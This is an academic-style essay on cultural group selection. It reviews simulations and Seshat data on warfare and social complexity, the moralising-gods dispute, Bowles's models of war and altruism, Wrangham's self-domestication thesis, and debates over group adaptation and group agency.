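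States attack neighbouring squares, and a state's strength depends on its size and its institutions. Suppose a state has a basic strength of 1 and each institution in each of its squares adds 1. A state of ten squares with five institutions in each has a strength of 51, and a state of the same size with two in each has a strength of 21. On flat land, an attack by the stronger state succeeds with a probability of (51 − 21)/(51 + 21), or about 42%, and an attack by the weaker one always fails. A state of 25 squares with two institutions in each also has a strength of 51, so size can make up for having fewer institutions. But large states break up more easily, and institutions help to prevent this.

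The winner annexes the square it attacked, and the defeated community may adopt the winner's institutions. Adoption is more likely if the winner has advanced military technology and less likely in the mountains. Military technology starts in farming squares next to the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards, because the steppe's horse-riding nomads developed or passed on chariots and cavalry.

Turchin and colleagues compared the results of their simulation with maps of actual states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They then switched off parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered.

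| Version of the simulation | Share of the variation in the maps explained |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 65% |
| Mountains make no difference | 48% |
| Military technology does not help to spread the winner's institutions | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |

This was a demanding test of the idea that intense warfare spread from the steppe, because the full simulation would have fitted the maps poorly if large states had arisen independently of the steppe. The simulation also explained about half or more of the variation across a broad range of settings, so the fit does not depend on one particular choice of them.

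But all four versions in the table include war between states and the spread of the winners' institutions, so the comparison does not test cultural group selection against a theory without it. Most of the fit comes from Turchin and colleagues' choice to put the military technology next to the steppe, where historians had traced it. Their maps also contain no information about institutions, so a simulation in which horses helped rulers control more land might match the same maps without any change in norms.

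The maps also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. They supply 7,941 data points, one for each farming square in each of three eras, but a single empire of 3 million square kilometres fills about 300 squares. The number of separate empires is therefore a better guide to the amount of independent evidence.

### Comparing causes of complexity

A later study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), did compare theories about what made societies larger and more complex. It used data from Seshat, a historical database, on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The researchers measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government, then tested whether 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, religion and warfare, predicted these measures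 a century later.

After trying more than 100,000 combinations, they found that the spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three measures. The variety and sophistication of weapons and armour, their measure of how intense warfare was, also helped predict them, as did the productivity of agriculture and the time since people had adopted it. In their equation for the size of societies, the arrival of both iron and cavalry raises the predicted size a century later by the equivalent of roughly doubling the population.

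The best models explained about 90% of the variation. Much of this is unsurprising, because a society usually resembles what it was a century earlier. Without the terms for a society's own past, the models still explained between 58% and 71%. Models that combined agriculture with warfare fitted much better than those that combined it with public works, trade and similar benefits of government.

This comparison could have counted against warfare theories. If rulers had built states mainly to manage irrigation or protect trade, irrigation or trade should have been a better predictor than weapons. The order of events also supports the role of warfare, since very large empires appeared in the major regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. *Rise of the war machines* (2021) found that the spread of military technology depended on earlier technology, world population and a region's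 connections to others. According to Turchin and colleagues, a society's complexity did not help to predict its military technology.

However, the 2022 study does not directly measure whether societies with more cooperative norms defeated the rest. Horses help an army to win, but they also help a government to move troops, messages and supplies afterwards. Turchin and colleagues themselves attribute the small territory of the Aztecs to the need to move everything on foot, and note that the Incas, who built a much larger empire, had llamas to carry loads. If transport limits the size of empires, cavalry could have produced larger ones without any selection for cooperation.

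Some of the measures also overlap. The score for specialised government includes professional soldiers and officers, and the one for hierarchy includes military ranks, so societies that invest in war will tend to score higher on both. The measure of size doesn't have this problem, and iron and cavalry predicted it just as strongly. But cavalry began in one part of the world and spread from there, so its arrival in dozens of regions is partly a single historical event. Any other change that spread across Eurasia in the same centuries could explain some of the effect.

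Independent tests would help, but most of the quantitative work relies on the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a 2026 review, counted eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. Turchin and colleagues themselves call for data on many more societies from Africa and the Americas.

Societies have also become simpler many times, but *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) reports that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases, as one would expect if something consistently favoured complex societies. Researchers could use the decreases to test the "mechanism-neutral" version of the theory by checking whether institutions decayed in states whose enemies had collapsed.

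### The dispute over moralising gods

Religion is one of the best-known proposed examples of a norm that spread through group competition. Belief in a god who knows everything, cares how people treat one another and punishes wrongdoers could make strangers behave honestly when no one else is watching. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, groups with such beliefs could therefore grow larger and expand at the expense of others. If these beliefs helped create the first large societies, they should have appeared before those societies.

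Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, reported the opposite. Using Seshat, they found that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had grown to more than about a million people, and that shared rituals generally came earlier. They concluded that such gods were not necessary for societies to become complex, though they might have helped hold together large empires with many peoples.

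The result depended on how the researchers handled missing evidence. In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and Bulbulia (2021) objected that the original analysis had treated the absence of evidence for moralising gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. Suppose a society believed in such a god for a thousand years but left written records only from the last three hundred, when it already had a million people. If researchers count the first seven centuries as a time without moralising gods, the belief seems to begin after the society became large. If they leave those centuries blank, the data do not show which came first. Beheim and colleagues' reanalysis of the data reversed the original finding.

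*Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply by one of the original researchers, argues that the reanalysis was itself flawed because it did not account for small societies that acquired moralising gods from larger ones through conquest or contact. In these places the god arrived before the local society grew, but it came from a society that was already complex. He argued that the original result held once the analysis allowed for this.

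*Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, by Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020), also criticised the study. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in July 2021 because, Retraction Watch reported, their own reanalysis had weakened their conclusions. But at the same time they submitted two corrected analyses that they said confirmed the original claim.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) asked what caused both complex societies and moralising religions, rather than which came first. They concluded that warfare and the resources to support it had promoted both. The two would then occur together even if neither caused the other. This agrees with their comparison of 17 causes, in which moralising gods did not help to predict later complexity. Both analyses rely on Seshat, so they do not settle doubts about how well it records early religious beliefs.

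Even a reliable date for the first moralising god in each region would provide only a limited test of cultural group selection. Such gods could have preceded a society's growth without contributing to it, and even if they appeared too late to produce the first large societies, they could have helped some empires defeat or outlast others. The dates are hard to interpret because of conquests and conversions, which are also how religions spread according to the theory. A better test would be to examine these events individually to see whether societies with moralising gods won wars and gained converts more often than equally large and well-armed societies without them.

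## Whether group competition shaped human social instincts

The empires and religions of the last few thousand years probably came too late to change human nature much. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, consider genetic changes in people's social instincts insignificant over the past 10,000 years. They argue that competition between groups shaped these instincts during the Pleistocene, the age of repeated glaciations that ended about 12,000 years ago. In their view, large modern societies work around a psychology that evolved for life in tribes.

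### From norms to genes

The tribal social instincts hypothesis starts with a change in culture. Judging from other apes, remote human ancestors learned little from one another and cooperated mainly with close kin. As people came to rely more on learning from each other, conformity and punishment led groups to settle on different norms, and competition between groups spread the more cooperative norms.

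These norms changed which individuals did well within each group. A man who could not control his temper risked exile or execution, and someone whose behaviour embarrassed the family had trouble finding a mate. Genes that made people feel shame, learn local rules readily and care about their group therefore became more common. People with these traits could sustain more demanding institutions, which widened cooperation and favoured these traits further. Chudek and Henrich suggest that people also evolved to notice markers such as dialect, because those who share a marker tend to share habits and are easier to coordinate with.

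In this account, competition between groups acts only on the norms. The genes spread by ordinary selection among individuals, because in any group that enforces such norms, docile people have more children than people whose neighbours keep punishing them. By the earlier calculation, even a 1% advantage in reproduction would make such genes common in under 12,000 years. Richerson and his co-authors think human societies became larger and more cooperative over some 250,000 years.

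The hypothesis also allows for victors absorbing the groups they defeat, which works against genetic group selection. The Nuer, cattle-herders in southern Sudan, expanded rapidly at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Their customs about marriage payments differed from the Dinka's and supported larger tribes, which could send more men into a fight. Many Dinka survived and joined the Nuer, which made the two peoples genetically more alike but need not have changed Nuer customs.

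It is uncertain whether Pleistocene people lived in tribes. Richerson and colleagues define a tribe as any group of families that cooperate under common institutions, however simple, and they argue that even the least organised foragers on record qualify. The Shoshone of the North American Great Basin spent most of the year in single families, but they kept peace with one another across a very large region and could assemble war parties of several hundred. But Richerson and colleagues concede that archaeology allows only weak inferences about how earlier people organised themselves.

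Evidence about living people fits the hypothesis without confirming it. According to *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, children pick up local norms and come to find compliance rewarding. But this psychology could have evolved wherever people punished rule-breakers, whether or not their groups competed. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) wrote that he knew of no documented case in which cultural group selection had led to genetic change.

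### War and genes for altruism

The economist Samuel Bowles has proposed a more direct route, in which war selects genes for altruism itself. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles simulated the evolution of parochial altruism, which combines helping one's own group at a personal loss with hostility to other groups. Neither trait could spread alone, because altruists bore that loss and hostile people missed out on the benefits of dealing with outsiders. The two could spread together because hostility led to wars and altruism helped groups win them.

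Whether this could have happened depends on how often groups fought and how much they differed genetically. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, estimated both. In his model, each group has a probability *k* of fighting a decisive war in each generation. The losers disappear, and the winners double in number and split into two groups. If groups are large, altruism spreads when

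*c* < 2*kλ* × FST/(1 − FST).

Here *c* is the share of average reproduction that an altruist gives up, and *λ* measures how much altruists improve their group's chance of winning. If *λ* is 2, a group with 55% altruists has a 60% chance of defeating a group with 50% altruists. The condition has the same form as the one Hillis and colleagues applied to winegrowers, with victory in war as the benefit to the group.

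Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, for example, war caused about 10% of deaths between 1893 and 1903. A group that fights has an even chance of losing on average, so this corresponds to a *k* of 0.2. FST among Aboriginal groups in the region is 0.04. With a *λ* of 2, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.042, or about 0.033, so altruism can spread if it reduces the altruist's reproduction by less than 3.3%. This is a substantial sacrifice, since without war a 3% loss would cut the share of altruists in a group from 90% to 10% in 150 generations.

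The table adds two neighbouring peoples. It leaves out what altruists gain from their own group's victories, because accepting a loss they recover this way is not strict altruism.

| People | Share of deaths due to war | Largest sacrifice if *λ* = 2 | Largest sacrifice if *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Bowles acknowledges that nobody can estimate *λ* for hunter-gatherers, although the results depend on it as much as on the amount of war. His calculations for these three peoples assume a *λ* of 2. The last column uses 0.5, the lower of two values in his earlier paper, *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006). At that value, a group with 55% altruists beats a group with 50% only 52.5% of the time.

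The earlier paper relied more on customs such as food sharing and monogamy, which make people's reproductive success more equal. If foragers pool two thirds of what they obtain, an altruist falls only a third as far behind everyone else, so altruism can spread even if the sacrifice is three times as large. In Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, Robert Boyd accepted that such customs could explain why altruism lasted but questioned whether they could explain how it began. This version of Bowles's theory, like the tribal social instincts hypothesis, requires norms to have come before the genetic changes.

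Bowles also considers a case in which the altruistic act is fighting in a war. Everyone in the losing group dies. In the winning group, one in five of the altruistic warriors dies and everyone else survives. If war causes 14% of deaths, fighting reduces the altruists' reproduction by 2.8%. More war would increase the warriors' losses and the benefit to their group in the same proportion, so it would affect how fast the warriors become more common or rarer, but not which of the two happens. At the FST of 0.04, they become more common if *λ* is above 1.2 and rarer if it is below, whether war causes 5% of deaths or 20%. The frequency of prehistoric war therefore matters most for kinds of altruism that people also practise in peacetime.

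### How much forager groups differ genetically

Bowles found 18 estimates of genetic FST among hunter-gatherers, with a median of 0.075. This is 15 times the genetic FST that Bell and his colleagues used for neighbouring nations, and close to their average cultural FST. The way groups divide may be one reason the median is so high. Yanomamo villages in the Amazon tend to split along family lines, which makes the new villages differ genetically as much as if they had a quarter of their actual population.

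In 2011, however, Kevin Langergraber and his colleagues argued that Bowles's estimates of genetic differences were too high. The right figure depends on which groups fought each other. Bowles's 2006 estimates range from 0.007 between camps of the !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 between Siberian populations. Bowles thinks that wars were probably most common on the boundaries between peoples with different languages, where genetic differences are larger. If most wars were between neighbouring bands of one people, a figure like the !Kung one would be more suitable. In that case, with as much war as among the Tiwi and a *λ* of 2, altruism could spread only if it reduced reproduction by less than about 0.6%.

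Chimpanzees present a further difficulty. Wrangham reports that they die in conflicts between groups at a rate of the same order of magnitude as mobile hunter-gatherers, and that their groups differ genetically at least as much as human ones. Bowles cites an FST of 0.102 for one subspecies and takes it as a sign that his human estimates are not too high. Putting that figure, the Tiwi rate of war and a *λ* of 2 into his 2009 formula implies that chimpanzees could evolve altruism that reduces reproduction by up to 9%, but they do not cooperate with large numbers of strangers as humans do.

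Bowles could reply that chimpanzees lack the customs of sharing that he considers crucial in his 2006 paper. He also leaves open whether war has favoured altruism in other animals. The first reply is stronger, but it means that war and genetic differences are not enough to explain what is distinctive about humans. The tribal social instincts hypothesis avoids this problem because chimpanzees do not build up elaborate norms over generations. So does any other theory in which culture or language is central.

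Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, add that genes for cooperation would not explain why some societies cooperate on a scale of millions while others hardly cooperate beyond the family. This is a good objection to a purely genetic theory, but Bowles claims only that people may have a genetic predisposition to altruism, and he does not treat culture as less important.

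### How common war was before farming

Bowles combined 15 archaeological estimates of the share of deaths caused by war with eight from records of recent foragers. The average was 14% in both sets. He left out farmers, herders and mounted hunters. The archaeological estimates vary widely. War caused 46% of deaths at one site in Nubia, compared with 3% at another site nearby and none at Gobero in Niger.

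These figures may be too high, because violent deaths attract researchers' attention and a skeleton often does not show whether the killer came from another group. They may also be too low, since many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the 19th century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

The age of the sites is a more serious problem. Only the two Nubian sites clearly date from before the end of the Pleistocene, and they are at most about 14,000 years old. The average is therefore weak evidence about the preceding 200,000 years, when most of the proposed genetic change would have taken place. Bowles offers one indirect argument for earlier war. Foraging populations can grow by more than 2% a year, but the human population hardly grew for 100,000 years. Frequent deaths in conflict would help to explain this, but famine and disease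 could explain it too.

Records of recent foragers are also open to dispute. Some peoples appear entirely peaceful, but Bowles notes that states may already have suppressed their wars. Gat (2015), in *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers*, argues that foragers fought as communities before farming or states existed. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, describes researchers as divided over whether war has a deep evolutionary history or is recent. He partly attributes the intensity of the debate to the assumption that the answer reveals whether people today are naturally peaceful or warlike.

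The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that conflict between groups was too rare in the Pleistocene to explain the cooperation of that period. This is a strong objection to Choi and Bowles, whose theory depends on war, but a much weaker one to Boyd and Richerson's version, in which norms can also spread because people copy successful neighbours or move to live with them. Those routes are even harder to detect in the archaeological record than war, so a defender who relies on them avoids Sterelny's objection but has almost no direct evidence for the period. *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, a later defence of the hypothesis, describes the role of these processes in the Pleistocene as the most persistent controversy in the field.

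### Friendly ties with outsiders

People often seek out strangers, which is surprising if war made them both generous to their own group and hostile to others. Grueter (2026), in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, reviews the evidence for xenophilia, or friendly relations with members of other groups. Stone that people carried over long distances suggests that exchange networks existed at least 300,000 years ago. The !Kung maintain partnerships in which one person gives a gift and the other returns one much later. In Tierra del Fuego, foragers who found a stranded whale announced it and let other communities onto their territory to share it.

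Such ties make sense for people who face local shortages, because a friend elsewhere may have food when they do not. But they do not reliably bring peace. In a sample of 98 societies, people exposed to shortages shared more within their communities but not beyond them. One comparison of traditional societies found less conflict where communities traded food with each other, but truces among the Turkana and their neighbours are usually short. Marriage between groups has an equally mixed record, and some anthropologists have found that peoples often fight the groups they marry into.

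This evidence counts against a fixed instinct of hostility towards all outsiders, but it does not rule out parochial altruism as one of several dispositions, which people express when they feel threatened. Marriage between groups is also a problem for Bowles's model, which depends on genetic differences that such marriages reduce. Richerson and his co-authors expect some friendliness to outsiders, since they think people are born ready to belong to a tribe but learn from their culture whether to treat another tribe as allies, enemies or clients. Their hypothesis is therefore hard to refute with evidence of either friendship or hatred.

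Many experiments on rival groups do not separate loyalty from hostility. In the games run by Puurtinen and Mappes, and in those run by Rebers and Koopmans, whatever players did for their own group also hurt the other. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv gave players a choice between two common pools. Both helped the player's own group equally, but contributions to one also took something from the rival group. Players who contributed usually chose the pool that did no harm, which is evidence that people can be willing to sacrifice for their group without wanting to hurt another. But these groups had no history, and players from groups with a long feud might choose differently.

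### Executing bullies

Human docility may have begun with conflicts inside groups. Wrangham argues that humans domesticated themselves by killing their most violent men. His argument concerns reactive, or impulsive, aggression rather than planned violence. When breeders selected foxes and mink only for tameness, the animals also developed physical features typical of domesticated species. Human skeletons show similar changes, including shorter faces and smaller teeth. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, which are about 315,000 years old and come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, already have some of these features. People today fight within their groups hundreds of times less often than chimpanzees do.

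In most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the best fighter dominates the other males and fathers the most young. A theory of how humans became docile has to explain what stopped such males from prospering. Female preference for gentler mates would have had little effect while aggressive males could coerce females. Wrangham argues that language allowed weaker men to plot together and kill a bully at little risk to themselves. Recent foragers also resort to execution when milder measures fail. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* cites a study of 22 killings among the !Kung, four of which researchers interpreted as executions of violent people with the community's approval.

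Wrangham's account relies on the same kind of genetic selection as the tribal social instincts hypothesis. In both, people punish aggressive individuals, and calmer ones leave more descendants. But Wrangham's account does not require competition between groups, because the men who kill a bully are themselves better off without him. Docility by itself is therefore poor evidence that competition between groups shaped human psychology.

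Wrangham also questions whether groups with less internal violence win more wars. Chimpanzee communities led by violent males fight lethal conflicts with their neighbours, and human societies that fight more wars tend to have more violence among their own members. The earlier comparison of Austronesian games suggested the opposite, since peoples who often fought outsiders had more cooperative games. Neither comparison settles the question, because war may make men violent at home even if the groups that control them best win.

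If Wrangham has interpreted the fossils correctly, the timing favours his theory. He quotes supporters of cultural group selection who accept that if genes for docility spread before people had sophisticated culture, culture is less likely to have caused their spread. But his theory requires that people could plan a killing in words more than 300,000 years ago, and he admits that the date of such language is speculative.

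Execution also explains less than the tribal hypothesis tries to. It can account for men who do not attack their companions over a slight, but not so easily for loyalty to thousands of strangers who share a dialect. Wrangham accepts that cultural group selection may have accelerated the process. The order of events could help distinguish the two accounts. If killing bullies came first, genes that reduce impulsive violence should be older than genes for tribal loyalty, whereas Richerson and his colleagues would expect both to have spread as institutions developed. Geneticists would have to identify these genes before they could test this.

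## Whether competition turns groups into agents

Loyal and docile people can cooperate in large numbers without their group having any goals of its own. Comparisons of human societies to organisms or ant colonies often conflate three claims. The first is that the members cooperate. The second is that the group has group-level adaptations, meaning traits that exist because they helped groups succeed as units. The third and strongest is that the group is a group agent, which forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently.

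Each claim can be true without the others. Strangers who push a car out of the snow are cooperating, but competition between groups did not shape what they do. A new committee can take a position on a budget even if it has no rivals and its members detest each other. Ant colonies divide their work in ways that helped earlier colonies succeed, and biologists can explain this without assuming that a colony has beliefs.

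### Fast deer and fast herds

George C. Williams used a herd of fast deer, the example Krasnow and Delton borrowed for their by-product argument, to show that a trait can benefit a group without being a group adaptation. The herd benefits from its speed, but speed evolved because it helped individual deer. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, call this "fortuitous group benefit". A herd would have a group adaptation if, for example, keen-eyed deer stood guard at their own risk, and this behavior had evolved because herds with guards outlasted herds without them.

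Price's equation, the basis of multilevel accounting, does not make this distinction. Suppose that fast deer have 12 offspring and slow deer have 10, whichever herd they live in. One herd is 80% fast and an equally large one is 20% fast. The faster herd has more offspring per deer, so the equation attributes part of the spread of speed to selection between herds, even though living in a fast herd does not affect how many offspring a deer has.

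Okasha and Paternotte consider another method, contextual analysis, which measures how much an individual's success depends on its group after accounting for the individual's own trait. The table gives the results of both methods for the deer and the cooperators in the worked case, as percentage-point changes in the trait's share of the whole population.

| | Fast deer | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|
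| Price's equation: between groups | +1.64 | +5.14 |
| Price's equation: within groups | +2.91 | −2.29 |
| Contextual analysis: effect of the group | 0 | +6.43 |
| Contextual analysis: effect of the individual's own trait | +4.55 | −3.57 |
| Total change | +4.55 | +2.86 |

Contextual analysis gives the answer Williams would want for the deer, but it can also indicate group selection when every group has the same number of offspring. For example, if each herd's pasture supports exactly 100 fawns, a fast deer does better among slow companions than among fast ones, so its success depends on its herd even though no herd outgrows another.

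### When a group resembles an organism

Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, set a stricter standard. They ask when natural selection would make groups look as though they were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. The "agent" in their mathematics only defines which outcomes count as better or worse, so it does not need to think.

They look for six links between selection and this imaginary goal. If every group is doing as well as it can, no existing gene should change in frequency and no rare mutant should spread. If all groups are doing equally badly, existing genes should again keep the same frequency, but some mutant should be able to spread. If groups differ in success, each gene should spread or decline according to how closely it is associated with successful groups. Finally, if no gene is changing and no mutant could spread, every group should be doing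 as well as it can.

*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the analysis to insect colonies in which only the queen breeds.

| Kind of group | Links that hold |
|---|---|
| Members are genetically identical | 6 |
| Members differ genetically but have equal expected reproduction | 4 |
| Members differ in both | 0 |
| One breeding queen with sterile workers | 6 |
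| Several queens, or workers that also breed | 0 |

Competition between groups is therefore not enough to produce group adaptation in Gardner and Grafen's sense. Selection within the group must also be absent or negligible. Few animals come close to meeting this condition. Even among social insects, a single queen completely monopolizes breeding only in some stingless bees and some ants. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but they police one another so effectively that Gardner and Grafen still consider the colony a good candidate for group adaptation.

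They also conclude that policing cannot itself be a group adaptation, because it has to exist before the group can evolve as a unit. This seems too strong for human customs. A community might start fining deserters because the fines suit its leading men, and its neighbours might later adopt the practice because communities with such fines win more battles. The practice would then be common because it helped groups, even if it began for another reason.

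Okasha and Paternotte accept Gardner and Grafen's general approach but dispute their ranking of clones above groups with equal reproduction. Gardner and Grafen ranked clones higher because a better group might need several different mutants, and nothing guarantees that they would end up together. Okasha and Paternotte reply that a better body may also need several mutations at once, and that Grafen's earlier work on individuals assumed they would occur together. Twyman and Gardner have since moved towards this view. They introduce new variants as complete groups instead of single individuals, and suggest that this might restore the missing links.

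Okasha and Paternotte also argue that genetic identity may be the wrong condition, because clones can differ in success if, for example, some receive more help than others. If the analysis covers every gene that could exist, all the links hold exactly when the members of each group are equally successful. If it covers only the genes present, the links hold for clones but can fail for groups whose members reproduce equally. Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between these definitions.

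Okasha and Paternotte's most important criticism for human groups is that a cluster of cloned aphids that ignore one another can meet Gardner and Grafen's standard, though Williams would not say that the cluster has group adaptations. They propose a thought experiment to test why a group's members are equally successful, in which a gene is changed in a few of them. If the altered aphids then do worse than their neighbours, the members had been equally successful only because they were alike. If all the members still do equally well, something must link their success.

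Human societies fall far short of Gardner and Grafen's standard because their members differ genetically and some raise more children than others. They come little closer when the standard is applied to learned norms, with copying in place of reproduction. Groups of clones have an FST of 1, far above the cultural FST between any two peoples in Handley and Mathew's Kenyan study.

Cultural group selection requires only the weaker claim that particular norms are common because they helped groups. Punishment can sustain both useful and harmful norms, but competition between groups could make the useful ones more common. A norm can therefore be a group adaptation in Williams's sense even if everyone who follows it benefits from doing so. Whether a particular norm is such an adaptation depends on its history, which is seldom well documented.

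### Traits that only an organised group can have

The group traits discussed so far are proportions, such as the percentage of members who cooperate. Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that such proportions leave out many of the most important properties of human groups. Most models treat cooperators as interchangeable, but people have different roles, and someone with a broken leg wants help from a person who can set bones. Smaldino calls an organised arrangement of different individuals an emergent group-level trait and regards it as a distinct unit of selection.

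Smaldino (2019) gives slime moulds as a biological example. When food is scarce, the single-celled amoebae gather into a slug that crawls to higher ground, where a few of them disperse to richer territory. No single amoeba has the form of the slug. The whaling crews of Lamalera, which Beheim and Bell used to illustrate the division of labour, are a human example, since a harpooner alone in a boat would catch few whales.

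Smaldino's argument implies that the usual surveys of individual opinions and habits could miss much of the variation on which competition between groups might act. Suppose two villages have the same numbers of harpooners, helmsmen and sailmakers, but only one has rules for forming them into crews. If a researcher records each person's occupation, FST between the villages is 0, even though the one with crews eats far better. A survey that asked about the rules might detect the difference.

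Explaining how such a trait spreads is harder. A visitor who learns to throw a harpoon has learned only one of the crew's roles. If a crew has four roles and a neighbouring village has an 80% chance of learning each one correctly, the village has only a 41% chance of learning all four. An organised trait may therefore spread more reliably when a group splits and each half keeps people in every role, or when a conqueror imposes the whole arrangement. Written rules and formal training make copying easier.

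Nonacs and Kapheim (2014), in *Cultural evolution and emergent group-level traits through social heterosis*, reply that existing theory already covers such cases. Social heterosis means that different kinds of individuals do better together than each kind does alone, which can maintain diversity within groups. This explains why a village might keep both harpooners and sailmakers, but it explains less well why one village organises them into crews and another does not. Competition would act on that difference in organisation. Smaldino seems right that organisation deserves separate study, but an efficient whaling crew is still not an agent with beliefs.

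### Whether "selection" adds anything to history

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in a 2012 essay that human groups do not replicate as genes do. A successful gene leaves many accurate copies of itself, whereas a successful kingdom usually becomes larger, richer or longer-lived without producing many little kingdoms with the same constitution. *Pinker takes on group selection*, by Collins, quotes him as saying that the traits in question are mostly cultural and that talk of group selection is often not "a precise implementation of the theory of natural selection". The essay leads Collins to ask more broadly whether cultural group selection adds anything to what people already call history.

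Part of the answer to Pinker's objection is that only the norms have to be copied, not the groups. When a village adopts its neighbour's rules for sharing water, the rules spread without a new village forming. Some groups do reproduce more literally, as in Boyd and colleagues' simulation of 50 groups, where settlers from a surviving group founded a new one with the same norm. A restaurant chain similarly opens every branch from one manual. Pinker's objection is therefore strong against treating every large empire as a successful replicator, but weaker against models that specify what is copied and how.

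The philosopher Azita Chellappoo raised a related problem in *When can cultural selection explain adaptation?* (2022). She argued that supporters of cultural selection often show only that a selection model can describe culture, when they need to show what it explains. If villagers design a good fishing rule and their neighbours copy it, selection may explain why the rule is common, but the rule works because the villagers designed it well.

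Selection could also explain the design if competition assembled it piece by piece. Suppose an institution has three parts, each part arises by chance in one group in 100 per generation, and groups soon lose a part unless competition spreads it. Without competition, in a population of 100 groups, all three parts would arise together in one group about once in 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years. But if groups without the newest part break up at the median New Guinea rate of 16.7% per generation and those with it survive, each part spreads to most groups in about 900 years, and some group has all three after roughly 2,000 years.

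A historian who recorded each war separately could miss this, so the concept of selection can add something to a historical account. But people who plan might also combine the three parts quickly. To show that competition produced an institution, researchers would need records of its successive versions and of whether groups with better versions replaced or influenced the others. The Alanya fishing rules would fail this test, since the villagers arrived at them by their own trial and error.

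Pinker also questions whether sacrifice for a group is altruism. He expects evolution to favour people who preach self-sacrifice to everyone except themselves, and he compares the people they manipulate to prey that blunders into a predator's path. This is a good reason not to infer that a strong group has kind members. An army of frightened conscripts can win a war, and conscription may then spread as a group-level adaptation that owes little to anyone's generosity.

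### Three voters and a contradiction

An army can act on a general's beliefs without having any of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that to be an agent, a group must have states that represent how things are, as beliefs do, and states that specify how things should be, as goals do. It must also be able to process these states and act on them. These conditions don't require the group to be conscious.

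The difficulty is keeping the group's judgments consistent. Suppose three elders must decide whether to move their herds to a distant pasture. They all agree that they should go if the pasture has water and the route is safe, and otherwise stay.

| | Is there water? | Is the route safe? | Should we go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First elder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second elder | Yes | No | No |
| Third elder | No | Yes | No |
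| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each elder's views are consistent, but if they decide every question by majority vote, the group holds that there is water, that the route is safe and that it should stay, which contradicts the rule they all accept. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions of this kind if it allows members to hold any consistent set of views, gives members equal weight and decides each question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question.

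Groups can avoid contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. The elders could vote only on the water and the route and then follow their rule, but they would go even though two of the three think they should stay. They could instead vote only on whether to go, but then the group would have no agreed reasons for its decision. A ruler who decides alone also avoids contradiction, but then the group's judgments are just the ruler's.

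List and Pettit conclude that to be consistent, a group must sometimes accept a judgment that most of its members reject, and that in this sense its judgments are its own. A sceptic can rightly answer that the elders' votes and their rule fully explain the decision, so no further mind is needed. But an outsider negotiating with the community may be able to predict what it will do from its declared judgments without knowing how any elder voted, and those judgments may outlast the elders. That seems enough to call the community an agent, provided the word implies no more than List and Pettit's conditions do.

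### Raiding parties, firms and states

A Turkana raiding party is strong evidence of cooperation but a poor example of a group agent. The warriors all want to capture livestock, and each man's beliefs, goals and fear of punishment can explain most of what the party does. The party also exists only for the raid. The community at home is a better candidate, because it has to judge who deserted and decide on a penalty. If it treats similar cases alike over the years, it has something like a settled view of warriors' duties. Punishing deserters could also be a group-level adaptation, although Mathew and Boyd's observations of recent raids do not show how the practice originally spread.

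Firms often meet List and Pettit's conditions more fully. A board can adopt a forecast, set a target and sign a contract that the firm still honours after every director has left. This doesn't require selection between firms, because lawyers and founders can design the procedures in advance. It doesn't require especially cooperative employees either, since a firm whose staff do the minimum for their pay can still pursue a consistent plan, if less successfully. Francois and colleagues' evidence that workers in competitive industries are more trusting is therefore relevant to cooperation, but it does little to show whether competition makes firms into agents.

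States have courts, budgets and treaties that outlast governments, but their size makes consistency difficult. When one ministry subsidises a crop while another pays farmers to stop growing it, it may make more sense to treat the ministries as separate agents. A state can also have goals that most of its people would reject, and may compel them to help. Turchin and colleagues found that war helped predict larger and more specialised governments. They did not measure whether these governments reached more consistent judgments, so their results do not show that war turns societies into agents.

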